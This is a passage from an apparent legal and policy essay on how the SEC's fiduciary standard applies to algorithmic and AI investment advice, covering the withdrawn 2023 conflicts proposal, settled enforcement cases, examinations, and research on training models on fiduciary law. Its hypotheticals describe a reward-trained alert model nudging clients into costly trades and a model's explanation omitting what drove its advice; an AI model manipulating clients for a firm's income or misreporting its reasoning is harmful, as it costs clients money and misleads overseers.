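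The most difficult case involves the model's developer. Suppose an advisory firm licenses a model whose developer has secretly sold placement to a fund company, and the firm receives none of the money. An interest other than the firm's is now influencing the advice. While the firm doesn't know, it seems better to treat this as a question of the duty of care. The firm should have asked the developer about paid placement, required a written answer and compared the model's choices with the funds' fees. Once it finds out, it can no longer present the advice as disinterested, and has to replace the model, remove the influence or tell its clients. If the developer had also given the firm a discount because of the placement income, the firm would have had a financial interest from the start, much as Robare did in Fidelity's payments.

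## The proposed rule on conflicts in predictive technology, and its withdrawal

The SEC has tried once to write a specific rule for the conflicts of interest that algorithms create. In July 2023, under Chair Gary Gensler, it proposed to stop firms from relying on disclosure when their software put the firm's interest ahead of an investor's. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### What the rule would have required

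The SEC's proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), fills 65 pages of the Federal Register and contains nearly identical rules for advisers and brokers. Its scope depended on three definitions.

*Covered technology* meant any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The SEC had large language models in mind, but it also gave the example of a spreadsheet that uses past market returns to suggest how to divide a client's money. The definition did not cover a web page that only displays an account balance or a chatbot that resets passwords.

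*Investor interaction* meant almost any contact with an investor, including advertising and trading in an account that the firm manages. The investor didn't have to use the software. If an employee picked a fund with a model's help and recommended it by email, the email counted. The proposal exempted only contacts that served purely legal or clerical purposes. The brokers' rule would have protected retail investors, while the advisers' rule would also have protected institutions and investors in private funds.

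Under the proposed rule, a *conflict of interest* existed whenever the technology took into account an interest of the firm or of someone who worked there, even if that interest was one of thousands of factors and carried very little weight. The 2019 Interpretation instead defines a conflict as an interest that might incline an adviser to give skewed advice.

A firm would have had to test its software for conflicts before first using it, before any material change, and periodically after that. It would then have had to determine whether each conflict put its own interest ahead of investors'. The SEC used performance fees as an example. A model that shows the adviser's likely fee beside the client's likely return takes the firm's interest into account but may do no harm, while one that screens out good investments because the fee would be too small puts the firm's interest first.

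The proposed rule would have required a firm to eliminate any conflict that put its interests ahead of investors' interests, or neutralize the conflict's effect, promptly after the firm discovered it or reasonably should have. The rule exempted conflicts that arose solely because the firm wanted to open a new account. Firms would also have had to write procedures, review them every year, and record each test and each time they overrode the software.

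A robo-adviser could eliminate a conflict by removing the data that reveals which funds are its own, or neutralize it by adding a "counterweight", such as giving more weight to the client's costs. A counterweight is harder to get right, as the earlier formula *C* + *w* × *F* shows, where *C* is the client's gain and *F* is the firm's income. Elimination sets *w* to zero, while neutralization might leave *w* at 1 and multiply *C* by some number *k*. If the firm's fund costs the client $275 and earns the firm $300, the model chooses the outside fund when *k* is above about 1.1. If the fund costs the client only $20 and the firm's income stays the same, *k* has to exceed 15. A counterweight that passes a test on one product could therefore easily be too weak for another.

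### The break with disclosure and consent

In *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, the law firm Dechert described the proposal as a move away from the "traditional disclosure-centered approach" to conflicts. Under the proposal, disclosure and consent would not have been enough to address a conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of investors' interests.

This was a smaller change for advisers than it sounds. They already may not put their own interest ahead of a client's, whatever they disclose, and they must already eliminate or mitigate a conflict that is too complicated to explain. The SEC conceded that, where a technology made full and fair disclosure impossible, the rule would specify the steps to take without changing the adviser's underlying obligation. The SEC's argument against disclosure was strongest for opaque models, but advisers' existing duty already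 prevented them from relying on disclosure in those cases.

The proposed rule's substantive additions were mandatory testing and record-keeping, and much broader coverage of brokers. It would have applied to every prompt, alert and ranked list that a broker showed its customers, not only to the broker's recommendations.

### An app that learns to prompt trading

Suppose an advisory firm's app sends clients alerts about their shares, and a model chooses the wording and timing. The firm rewards the model when a client trades soon after an alert. The model learns that "Your stock is moving fast", sent just after the market opens, raises the average client's trades from two a month to five. An affiliated broker earns $1.50 on each trade, so across 200,000 clients the alert earns the broker an extra $900,000 a month. Each extra trade costs the client about $2 in the gap between buying and selling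 prices, or $72 a year at three extra trades a month.

Under the existing duty, the firm has a conflict because its affiliate earns more when clients trade. It must eliminate the conflict or tell clients specifically that the affiliate earns money on each trade and that the app selects alerts that lead to trades. Clients could consent by keeping their accounts open. If the alert amounts to advice to trade, the firm also needs a reasonable basis for it, even if clients consent to the conflict. The firm could reply that the alert is only news. No rule specifically requires the firm to test the alert before sending it, and if the SEC sued under section 206(2), it would have to prove that the firm was negligent.

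The proposal would have covered the alert whether or not it was advice, because providing information counted as an investor interaction. It would have applied even though nobody gave the model any revenue figures, because the SEC wrote that software could consider a firm's profits indirectly, by encouraging trades that raise them. The firm would have had to test the alert, for instance by withholding it from a random half of clients and comparing the two groups' trades, costs and returns. If the extra trades cost clients $72 a year and gained them nothing, the firm would have had to drop the alert, stop rewarding the model for trades, or weight clients' costs heavily enough to remove the effect, even if it had disclosed the $1.50.

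The case would be less clear if the firm had rewarded the model only for getting clients to open the app. More trading would then be a side effect, and the firm could argue that the model did not take the firm's interests into consideration. The SEC told firms to look for factors that act as proxies for their interests, but the rule's text did not mention proxies.

The two regimes differ most for a broker whose customers choose their own trades. If the alert isn't a recommendation, Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply, and the broker is subject only to the general antifraud laws and the rules of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The proposal would have treated the broker much like the adviser.

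### The case for the rule

At the meeting where the SEC voted on the proposal, Gensler said that if an app uses a function to optimize for its own interests as well as the investor's, "therein lies a conflict" (InvestmentNews' *SEC proposal would require brokers, advisors to remediate conflicts*). Commissioners Caroline Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga voted with him for the proposal (Jim Hamilton blog, 2023).

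The SEC argued that software can spread a conflict to many investors before anyone notices. A model may also come to favor products that pay the firm more, so a firm that checked it only once could miss a conflict that developed later. The SEC anticipated that a chatbot trained on a firm's past conversations with investors could reproduce the sales tactics in them.

It argued that a single disclosure at the start of a relationship would be too general, since the conflicts change as the model adapts to each investor, while disclosures with every alert would be too frequent for anyone to read. It also argued that some prompts work on habit and impulse, so telling people about them may not weaken the effect. This second argument is more persuasive for a flashing alert than for a choice between two funds, where a client who sees both fees can act on them.

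The SEC also had some evidence that investors were worried. Its 2021 request for comment on apps' use of games, alerts and similar features drew more than 2,300 responses. One, from a professional game designer, described moving from value investing to day trading while using such apps. However, the respondents were not a representative sample, so the SEC couldn't use their letters to estimate how much these features cost investors on average.

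### The case against

The two commissioners who voted no, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticized the definition of covered technology. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, pointed out that it covered spreadsheets and math formulas. Uyeda thought the definition could include a simple electronic calculator, according to DarrowEverett's *Danger, Does Not Compute*.

They were right that the proposed rule was broad, since the SEC itself had used the spreadsheet as an example. The SEC replied that simple tools would need only simple checks. A spreadsheet that doesn't take the firm's income into account has no conflict to remove, but the firm would still have had to check it and keep a record of the check.

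The SEC estimated that finding and fixing conflicts would cost $11,150 in the first year for a firm with simple technology and $156,100 for one with complex technology. The total for roughly 18,000 firms was about $461 million in the first year and $231 million in each later year, excluding the cost of written procedures and records. Peirce found the estimated hours hard to reconcile with the work the SEC described, and expected small firms to give up useful tools. She also asked how a firm could ever be confident that it had found the one conflicted factor among thousands.

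Peirce objected more broadly that the SEC had lost faith in investors' ability to think for themselves. She also considered the rule unnecessary, because advisers were already fiduciaries and the SEC could already pursue bad actors. Uyeda likewise thought the proposal duplicated existing rules, and feared it would lead to a "check the box" mentality. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the proposal "entirely unworkable" and urged the SEC to abandon it.

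The objection that the proposal duplicated existing duties is strong against the rule for advisers, because its central test restated a duty they already had. The objection is weaker against the testing requirement, which the existing duty may imply but doesn't state, and weakest for prompts from brokers that aren't recommendations.

Peirce also asked why AI should need special rules when humans are even more complex. The best answer is that models are much easier to test than people. That supports a duty to test models, but it is a much weaker reason to reject disclosure as a way to handle conflicts of interest in software while accepting it for people.

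### The Fifth Circuit and the SEC's authority

The SEC based the advisers' rule on section 211(h) of the Advisers Act, which Congress added in 2010. That section lets the SEC restrict conflicts of interest that it considers contrary to the public interest and the protection of investors. A parallel provision covers brokers, but Peirce doubted that it reached contacts with investors that stop short of a recommendation. In a letter released by Rep. Wagner's office, members of Congress argued that if the SEC wants to be a technology regulator, it "should seek explicit authority from Congress".

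Less than a month after proposing the rule, the SEC adopted a separate package of rules for advisers to private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds. Among other things, the rules required quarterly statements of fees and performance and restricted special terms for favored investors. Industry groups sued, and on June 5, 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole package in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*.

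The SEC had relied on section 211(h) there as well, but the court held that this section concerns retail customers and gives the SEC no power over private funds. The SEC had also relied on section 206(4), which lets it define and prevent fraud. The court held that the SEC must define the fraudulent practice it wants to prevent and show that its rule is closely connected to preventing it, and that the SEC had done neither.

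The decision did not directly concern the predictive technology proposal, but it badly weakened the part that protected investors in private funds. The part that protected retail clients was easier to defend, because section 211(h) explicitly mentions conflicts of interest and the court had just read it as a provision about retail customers. The SEC would have had more trouble falling back on section 206(4). *Capital Gains* shows that an undisclosed conflict can operate as a fraud, but a fully disclosed conflict is hard to define as fraudulent, and the proposal's main novelty was that it also covered disclosed conflicts.

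### Withdrawal

On June 12, 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states only that the SEC does not intend to issue final rules and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act in any of these areas. The notice contains no finding that the existing duty is adequate or that the SEC lacked authority.

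Nine days earlier, Paul Atkins, by then chairman, had told Congress that the SEC would consider "how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build", according to Seward & Kissel. The remark suggests he shared the critics' concern about duplication, but he was speaking about rulemaking in general. The insurance industry's retirement association, which had lobbied against several of the proposals, welcomed the decision in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

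In the same notice, the SEC withdrew a 2022 proposal that would have set minimum requirements for advisers who outsource certain functions. That rule might have mattered to a firm that licenses its model from a developer and can't inspect how the developer trained it.

The SEC does not appear to have proposed a replacement for either rule by December 2026, and its deregulatory agenda makes one unlikely soon.

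### A rule with a standard inside it

The SEC called its proposal "sufficiently broad and principles-based" to keep up with new technology. The central test was a standard, since whether software put the firm's interest "ahead" depended on the facts and circumstances. The SEC also proposed detailed requirements for procedures, reviews and records. A firm could have met all of these requirements and still broken the rule by missing a conflict it should have found, so it would have had the paperwork of an enumerated rule without the certainty that such a rule normally provides.

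A narrower rule might have avoided this. The SEC could have barred firms from using their income from each investment as an input to software that recommends investments to retail clients, and required them to test whether changing that income changes the recommendation. Examiners could check compliance with both requirements. Such a rule would not cover the trading alert, but the fiduciary duty would still apply to an adviser that sent it. The 2023 episode is better evidence against a broad rule meant to cover every technology than against specific rules for algorithms.

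Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether firms could have complied with it when using language models. The SEC acknowledged that firms might be unable to identify every conflict in a "black box" model. It suggested building in features that let the model explain its outputs, and asked commenters whether this was possible. Later research gives reason to doubt that it would have worked, since a model's explanation can leave out what drove its advice. The rule might have kept language models out of retail advice, or it might have led firms to keep records of plausible explanations that revealed little about conflicts. Comparing a model's behavior with and without the conflict looks more reliable, but no firm ever had to show the SEC that it had done enough of this testing to comply.

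## How the standard has been enforced against automated advisers

The SEC brought cases over advisers' software years before any firm gave advice through a language model. The ten firms described below all settled, so no court ruled on the SEC's theories. The SEC charged each firm under section 206(2) or another provision that requires only negligence.

### Models with known flaws

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a computer model that picked stocks largely without human involvement. One component estimated the risks of each stock, and another, the optimizer, weighed those risks against expected returns to build a portfolio. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), two programmers linked a new risk component to the optimizer in April 2007, and nobody independently checked their code. Some risk figures reached the optimizer as decimals and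 others as percentages, and the code failed to convert them. The optimizer could therefore treat a 4% risk, recorded as 0.04, as 0.04%. It gave far too little weight to risks shared by a whole industry or country, and clients began to complain that their portfolios held too much of certain industries.

An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told the staff who knew to keep quiet and to leave the error in place until the next version. In July the firm told a client that market volatility explained its poor results. In September the firm's investment committee approved a correction, although some members didn't know about the error. The firm disclosed the error to SEC examiners on March 31, 2010, the day they arrived for an inspection, and to its clients two weeks later. The error had affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios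 and cost clients $216.8 million. The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty.

The SEC found that hiding the error and delaying the correction breached the firm's fiduciary duty under section 206(2). It did not treat the programmers' mistake itself as a breach of that duty, and it addressed the lack of checks before launch under a separate rule on compliance programs, discussed below. An adviser whose model turns out to be wrong is therefore not automatically in breach, but it has very little time to decide what to do once someone at the firm knows of the error.

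Rosenberg's own case was more serious because the SEC found that he had also violated section 206(1), which requires scienter. Code has no state of mind, but Rosenberg had ordered his staff to conceal the error. InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life* reported the sanction.

AEGON USA Investment Management told investors that it ran certain funds with quantitative models, but an inexperienced junior analyst had built the models alone, and they contained numerous errors. When the firm learned of the errors, it stopped using the models without telling investors why. In 2018, it and three affiliates agreed to pay about $97 million.

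The hedge fund manager Two Sigma knew by March 2019 that its trading models had weaknesses that could hurt clients' returns, but it did not adequately address them until August 2023. Employees could change the settings of live models without approval. One of them altered more than a dozen models, which raised some funds' returns and cost others about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and, as Morrison Foerster (2025) reported, settled with the SEC for $90 million in January 2025. The charges included failing to supervise the employee and violating whistleblower rules. In September 2025 the SEC sued a former researcher at the firm, Jian Wu, accusing him of manipulating models to increase his pay.

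Two Sigma is the closest the SEC has come to a pure duty of care case about software, because the firm had told no lie about its models comparable to AXA Rosenberg's. The SEC objected that the firm knew about a danger to clients and left it in place for more than four years. That reasoning would easily extend to an advisory firm whose engineers report that its chatbot mishandles clients who need their money soon, and whose managers put off the fix until the next release.

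### Software that did not do what clients were told

The two best-known cases against robo-advisers both concern tax-loss harvesting. The software sells an investment that has fallen in value and buys a similar one to keep the portfolio close to its intended mix. The client can then set the loss against taxable gains. A $1,000 loss saves $150 for a client who pays 15% tax on gains. The tax authorities temporarily disallow the loss if the client buys substantially the same security within 30 days before or after the sale, a transaction known as a wash sale.

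Wealthfront told clients that it would monitor their accounts for trades that might cause wash sales, but it didn't. Over about three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used the service. In December 2018, the SEC charged the firm under section 206(2) for the false claim, and also charged it for using client testimonials on Twitter and paying bloggers who referred customers. Wealthfront paid $250,000. The harm to most clients was probably small, since a wash sale usually only delays a tax benefit.

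Betterment's clients lost more, about $4 million in potential tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts, or roughly $160 per account. Between 2016 and 2019 the firm switched its software from scanning certain accounts for losses every day to every other day, and didn't tell the clients. It also failed to disclose a programming limit that affected some accounts, and two coding errors stopped the software from harvesting losses for others. In April 2023 Betterment agreed to pay $9 million, again for negligent violations, and the money went toward compensating clients.

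Scanning every other day is a reasonable way to run such a service. It was a breach because Betterment had promised a different schedule. The SEC would have had no complaint about the frequency if Betterment had described it accurately from the start.

Firms that use language models are more exposed to this kind of mistake than Betterment was. A robo-adviser's behavior changes when someone at the firm edits the code, but a service built on a licensed model can change when the developer updates the model, leaving the firm's brochure out of date. The firm has to check the brochure against the service's behavior after every update, including updates it didn't ask for.

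### Cash that earned money for the bank

Schwab launched its robo-adviser in 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory fee. Each portfolio kept between 6% and 29.4% of the client's money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Schwab's profit on clients' cash works much like a fee. Suppose a client has $50,000 in the service, 10% of it in cash, and the bank earns 3% on that $5,000 and pays her 0.5%. Schwab makes $125 a year, the same as an adviser charging 0.25% would collect. If she paid a fee instead, she would see it on her statement and the $5,000 would be invested.

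Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. The SEC found that Schwab had set the cash levels with a minimum income for its bank in mind, and that its own data showed the cash would lower clients' returns for the same risk under most market conditions. In June 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty. The charges, which again required only negligence, were based on misleading statements and an inadequately disclosed conflict of interest.

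The SEC could have argued more boldly that a firm would struggle to form a reasonable belief that a portfolio is in the client's best interest if its own analysis shows that the portfolio earns less at the same risk, regardless of what it discloses in its brochure. Schwab could have replied that cash reassures nervous clients, and experts would have disagreed about how much a 29.4% cash allocation helps. The SEC avoided that dispute by charging Schwab over its disclosures.

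BlueCrest, a London hedge fund manager, also put its own interests first. It moved its best traders to a private fund for its partners and employees, and replaced them in the clients' fund with an algorithm that imitated other traders' positions. The algorithm earned less, with larger swings in value. BlueCrest didn't properly disclose any of this to the clients' fund or its investors, and in 2020 it paid $170 million, which the SEC arranged to return to the investors. A firm using AI could do something similar by reserving its best model, or its people, for its most profitable clients and giving everyone else something cheaper. Offering two levels of service is lawful as long as clients know which one they are getting and the cheaper one still meets the duty of care.

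### Claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating how much a product relies on AI. Delphia had told clients between 2019 and 2023 that it fed data about their spending and social media activity into an AI that chose investments. It had no such capability. Global Predictions, whose contract also contained the release of claims described earlier, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't back this up. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Both cases involved section 206(2) and the SEC's advertising and compliance rules.

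Automated advisers were advertising falsely before the AI boom. On the day it charged Wealthfront, the SEC also fined Hedgeable $80,000 for misleadingly comparing its clients' returns with those of two competitors. Hedgeable had used returns from fewer than 4% of its accounts, which had done better than average.

These cases turned on whether advisers described their use of AI accurately, which has little to do with whether AI gives good advice. Delphia would have been just as liable if its real method had beaten the market, and an adviser that uses a poor model but describes it accurately is not AI-washing.

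### Why so few cases concern the advice itself

In nine of the ten settlements, the SEC's case depended on something the firm told clients or failed to tell them. The exception was the Two Sigma case, which concerned control over the firm's models. None of the ten firms settled a charge that its software had recommended the wrong portfolio for a client's age, income and debts.

One explanation is that misstatements are easier to prove. The SEC can compare Betterment's description of its service with its code and show that they differ. To prove that a portfolio with 70% in stocks was wrong for a particular client, the SEC would need full details of her finances and an expert, and the firm would hire its own expert. A regulator that prefers settlements to trials will naturally choose misstatement cases.

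The SEC can also bring cases that start from bad recommendations. In 2020, two Wells Fargo firms paid $35 million over charges of supervision and compliance failures. Their employees had recommended that retail customers buy funds that move opposite to an index. The funds were meant to be held for no longer than a day, but these customers kept them for months or years.

This pattern gives firms an unfortunate incentive to promise as little as possible. Betterment could have written that it scans accounts "regularly", and Wealthfront could have left monitoring for wash sales to the client. Competition limits this, since customers are unlikely to choose a service that promises nothing, and the 2019 Interpretation requires good advice whatever the brochure contains. But a firm trying to reduce its practical risk of an SEC case would spend money on checking its marketing before checking its advice.

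The orders also offer less help with language models than they appear to. AXA Rosenberg's code failed to do something its programmers intended, so anyone who understood the intention could see the error. A language model that recommends 90% in stocks to a 62-year-old who calls herself aggressive hasn't departed from its code, so there is no line of code to correct, and the firm and the SEC might disagree about whether anything went wrong. The cases establish that a firm must promptly fix a known flaw and tell clients about it, but they don't establish what counts as a flaw in advice that no one specified.

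### The compliance rule

Rule 206(4)-7, which the SEC adopted in 2003, comes closer to regulating how a firm builds and runs its software. It applies to advisers that have registered or should have. They must adopt and carry out written policies "reasonably designed to prevent violation" of the Advisers Act, review them at least once a year, and appoint a chief compliance officer. (The SEC had added a requirement to document the yearly review in writing, but it fell with the rest of the private fund rules in the Fifth Circuit in 2024.)

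A firm can break this rule without breaking any other, even if no client lost money or received false information. The SEC expects each firm to identify the risks in its own business and then write policies for them, so a generic manual bought from a consultant may not satisfy the rule even if the firm follows it.

The rule does not mention software, but SEC lawyers applied it to code in AXA Rosenberg. They considered the coding process a serious risk because the model could work as clients expected only if its code was accurate. The firm's compliance program did not do enough to identify and reduce the risks in how staff developed, tested and changed the model, so an error persisted for more than two years. The firm's escalation policy required staff to report any breakdown in risk controls that cost $25,000. The small group of trusted employees who controlled the model had no compliance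 duties and did not follow the policy.

By the same reasoning, a firm with an AI adviser must decide who may change the model, its instructions or its list of products, and have someone else check each change before it reaches clients. Two Sigma's employee would have found it much harder to put his settings in place if a second person had needed to approve them.

Oversight of vendors is harder, because most advisory firms will license a model they can't inspect. The SEC withdrew its proposed outsourcing rule in 2025, so this oversight still depends on the compliance rule. A firm can at least require the model's developer to announce updates in advance, disclose any paid placement and let the firm keep using the old version while it checks the new one. A small adviser may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company, and would then have to detect changes itself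 or use the model for fewer tasks.

Records matter more with language models than they did with scoring tables. As part of its settlement, AXA Rosenberg hired a consultant to review how it documented errors and preserved old versions of its code. Suppose a client complains in September about advice she received in February, and the firm replaced its model in March. The firm can't reconstruct why she got that advice unless it kept the conversation, the instructions and the product data, and noted which model it was using. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) recommends that firms also archive the prompts their employees type, since the SEC may ask for them. The article warns that if a firm bans AI tools completely, employees may just use them without its knowledge.

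The rule does not require a person to approve every recommendation, but a firm that promises human review has to provide meaningful review. An employee who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, barely enough time to read the client's file. The firm would do better to have that employee study 20 difficult cases properly, use automatic checks for the rest, and tell clients that it does this.

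*AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reported an industry survey in which 85% of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up 28 percentage points from 2025. A month later, *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) found that few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI or on their vendors' cybersecurity.

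### What examiners will look for

The SEC's Division of Examinations inspects registered firms and publishes its priorities each year. The SEC (2026) announced the list for fiscal 2027 on October 23, 2026. The list begins with advisers' fiduciary obligations, conflicts of interest, recommendations and compliance programs, and includes AI under emerging technologies. It isn't exhaustive and, as a staff statement, has no legal force.

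Some of the priorities concern the quality of advice. According to Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, examiners will check whether an investment's liquidity, volatility, time horizon and costs, including exit costs, fit the client's profile, and will consider how it might perform in different market conditions. This is roughly the duty of care described in the 2019 Interpretation, and it applies whether a person or a model chose the investment. Examiners will also look for fee rebates and conflicts in how firms manage clients' cash, which would cover an arrangement like Schwab's. Newly registered advisers will get extra attention, and many companies that plan to give advice through AI will be new.

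Under the previous year's priorities, as Dorsey (2025) summarized them, examiners were to check that firms described their automated tools accurately, that their controls matched those descriptions, and that the resulting advice met the firms' legal obligations. Hunter cites Morrison Foerster's observation that the new list puts more weight on how firms defend themselves against AI-based threats, such as a faked voicemail in which the chief executive orders a transfer. This is a sensible response to a growing danger, but a firm with excellent defenses against deepfakes may still run a chatbot that gives poor advice, which examiners can still ask about under the heading of fiduciary duty.

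The division also plans to use AI in its own examinations to supplement examiners' judgment. Hunter quotes the law firm Proskauer's prediction that examiners with these tools "may simply find more". The effect could be largest for automated advice, because a firm's logs may hold a million conversations, of which a human team could read only a few hundred.

### What Daly has told advisers

Brian Daly, the SEC's investment management director, has publicly discussed AI in most detail when speaking about proxy voting, in which advisers vote on shareholder proposals for the clients whose shares they manage. Advisers with large portfolios may face thousands of votes a year, and many rely on outside firms for recommendations. Daly told the New York City Bar Association on January 8, 2026 that an AI agent could read hundreds of companies' documents, compare them with the adviser's stated values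 and recommend votes "pretty much, for free". The day before, JPMorgan's asset management arm had announced that it would replace those outside firms with AI for votes at US companies.

Under the conditions he attached, according to ESG Dive, an adviser must make sure its use of AI meets its fiduciary responsibilities of transparency, auditability and consistency, and must train the agent and oversee its output. Bloomberg Law noted that he also opposed letting models that carry out their own recommendations replace human judgment.

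An examiner could check all three qualities fairly easily, but they don't guarantee good votes. A model that always voted with management would be transparent, auditable and perfectly consistent. Proxy voting is also an unusually easy case, because the adviser can write down its voting policy beforehand and compare each vote with it. A retail client rarely has a written policy on how to balance her comfort now against her comfort in old age. Daly's line on human judgment would also cause more trouble in retail advice, since a robo-adviser that rebalances a million accounts overnight already carries out its own recommendations, and the SEC has accepted such services for years. He may have meant only agents with real discretion.

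Daly prefers talking with firms to writing rules. In December 2025, according to Proskauer, he favored targeted steps and continued contact with the staff. In February he said that concerns about liability were slowing the use of AI. According to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026), he also cited quantitative models as a technology that the industry had learned to manage through standard disclosures and compliance practices. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because an error in AXA Rosenberg's quantitative model caused losses for its clients. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026) quotes his promise to firms with proposals that "every idea will be heard".

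His October message that advisers should not wait for AI guidance fits this approach, though The Professions Cloud reported it secondhand. The message is fair about the law, since the duty already applies, but less fair to firms that want to know how much checking is enough. They must decide for themselves and may hear the SEC's view only from an examiner. The SEC did schedule a public roundtable for November 9 on how market participants use AI, its risks and costs, and what the agency could do to support it, according to Alois (2026) in *SEC And AI*, though a roundtable only collects views and doesn't bind anyone.

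### Fewer cases and earlier inspections

Enforcement has two weaknesses as a way of protecting the clients of automated advisers: it comes late, and there is now less of it. Betterment's clients were losing tax benefits in 2016, but the SEC did not settle the case until 2023. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's total enforcement actions fell 40% in two years, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the enforcement division lost hundreds of employees over roughly the same period.

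David Woodcock, who runs the division, rejects case counts as a measure of success. He can cite the $731 million the SEC returned to harmed investors in fiscal 2026, nearly three times the previous year's figure, although money often reaches investors years after the SEC brings a case. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (2026) found that cases against advisers remained a top priority, and WilmerHale reports that adviser cases and offering frauds dominated the new cases in fiscal 2026. But two sweeps over misleading Forms ADV inflated the number of adviser cases, which were again largely about what firms had written.

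Woodcock's priorities are fraud, market manipulation, insider trading, false financial reporting and abuses of investors' trust. Careless advice from a model doesn't fit that list well, because nobody lies or steals and each client may lose only $160. Clients also can't sue for damages themselves under the Advisers Act. According to InvestmentNews, the SEC had not announced any penalty against an advisory firm over its employees' use of AI as of November 2026. It doesn't appear to have brought a case over investment advice from a language model either, though few registered firms have offered such advice to the public for long.

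Examiners can catch problems before clients lose money, which is the best reply to the critics. When they inspected robo-advisers in the years before 2021, they found firms that built portfolios from only a few facts about the client, a failure of care that had not led to any enforcement case. AltsWire reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins has said examinations shouldn't be a "gotcha" exercise. A firm that expects help instead of a penalty may be more willing to show an examiner its test results.

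The cases only partly support this reply. AXA Rosenberg disclosed its error because an examination was imminent, but by then it had corrected the code and its clients had lost the money. Delphia admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had never used clients' data as advertised, but continued to make similar claims until 2023. Inspections seem to work best on problems that show up in documents, such as a thin questionnaire or a bad contract, and less well on flaws hidden in a model or firms that ignore what examiners tell them. They also reach only a minority of advisers in any year.

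Examiners also send their findings to the firm privately. The firm may fix its chatbot, but its competitors learn nothing unless the staff later publish a summary, as they did in June 2026 for conflicts of interest. Enforcement orders, by contrast, are public and detailed, and other firms' lawyers read them closely. If the SEC means to rely on inspections for AI advice, it could publish a similar anonymized summary of what examiners have found in firms' chatbots. This would take little work and would give firms the examples that the settled cases don't provide.

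## Training and testing a model against the standard

A developer can learn little from the SEC's settled cases about what to train an advice model to do. Some researchers think the fiduciary standard could be the training goal, because it covers what an adviser should do in situations the client's instructions don't address.

### The stated goal and the intended one

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) makes the general case for training AI systems on law, so that they can apply standards such as "reasonable" to events nobody foresaw, as people do. Nobody can list the right action for every situation an AI system will meet, and any score that developers train it to maximize is only a stand-in for what people want. Lawyers use such standards to fill similar gaps in contracts.

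Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, applied the idea to an AI adviser. A client tells it to maximize her wealth at retirement, but she wants to retire comfortably. Suppose she is 55 and will need $400,000 at 65. One portfolio will almost certainly give her $500,000. Another has a 20% chance of $5 million and an 80% chance of $100,000, which averages $1,080,000. A program that maximizes expected wealth picks the second, which has an 80% chance of leaving her without enough money to retire.

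In Nay's story, the designers then tell the program to maximize the probability that the client has a comfortable minimum. The program reaches the minimum on paper, with assets the client can't sell without destroying their price. In the third version, the client adds "serve as a fiduciary to me". Nay thinks these words do what a longer list of instructions couldn't, because courts have judged the conduct of many fiduciaries and a model can learn from the courts' opinions.

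Nay quotes the SEC's reason for keeping its standard broad, then reverses Kaplow's account of costs by arguing that a model is expensive to train on a standard but can then apply it to new situations cheaply. Nay is right about the cost of producing an answer, but the answer may still be wrong, and there are few decided cases on advisers' duties for a model to learn from.

The argument from legitimacy is more persuasive. If developers train a model on their own idea of ethics, nobody outside the company has the authority to settle disagreements about it, whereas courts can settle disagreements about a legal standard. A judge doesn't need to understand how an adviser's model works to decide whether the adviser hid a commission.

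The phrase "serve as a fiduciary to me" works only if the model has learned to act on it. In the story, Nay assumes that researchers have already confirmed this, but when Bakshi and colleagues later told seven models to act in the client's best interest, the models' advice hardly changed. The idea has nevertheless grown into a research field called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines the field as designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods, and presents it as a complement to other approaches.

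### Can a model recognize a breach?

Nay also tested how much models had already learned about the fiduciary standard. A legal data company exported more than 18,000 opinions, issued from 2018 to 2022, in which US federal district courts and state courts mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, broke each opinion into steps consisting of a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. It also filtered out opinions where it had little confidence in the result. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps.

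The tested models received only the situation and the action, and had to predict whether the court's view was positive or negative. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 78%, its immediate predecessor 73%, and a small model from 2020 called Curie 27%. Curie probably did worse than chance because models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct.

Nay called these results provisional, and paralegals had yet to check the data. GPT-3.5 had also written the questions it later answered, and their wording sometimes revealed the answer. In one published example, plaintiffs accuse a bank of failing to monitor its retirement plan's investments, and the action reads "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments," so a reader could guess the court's view without legal training.

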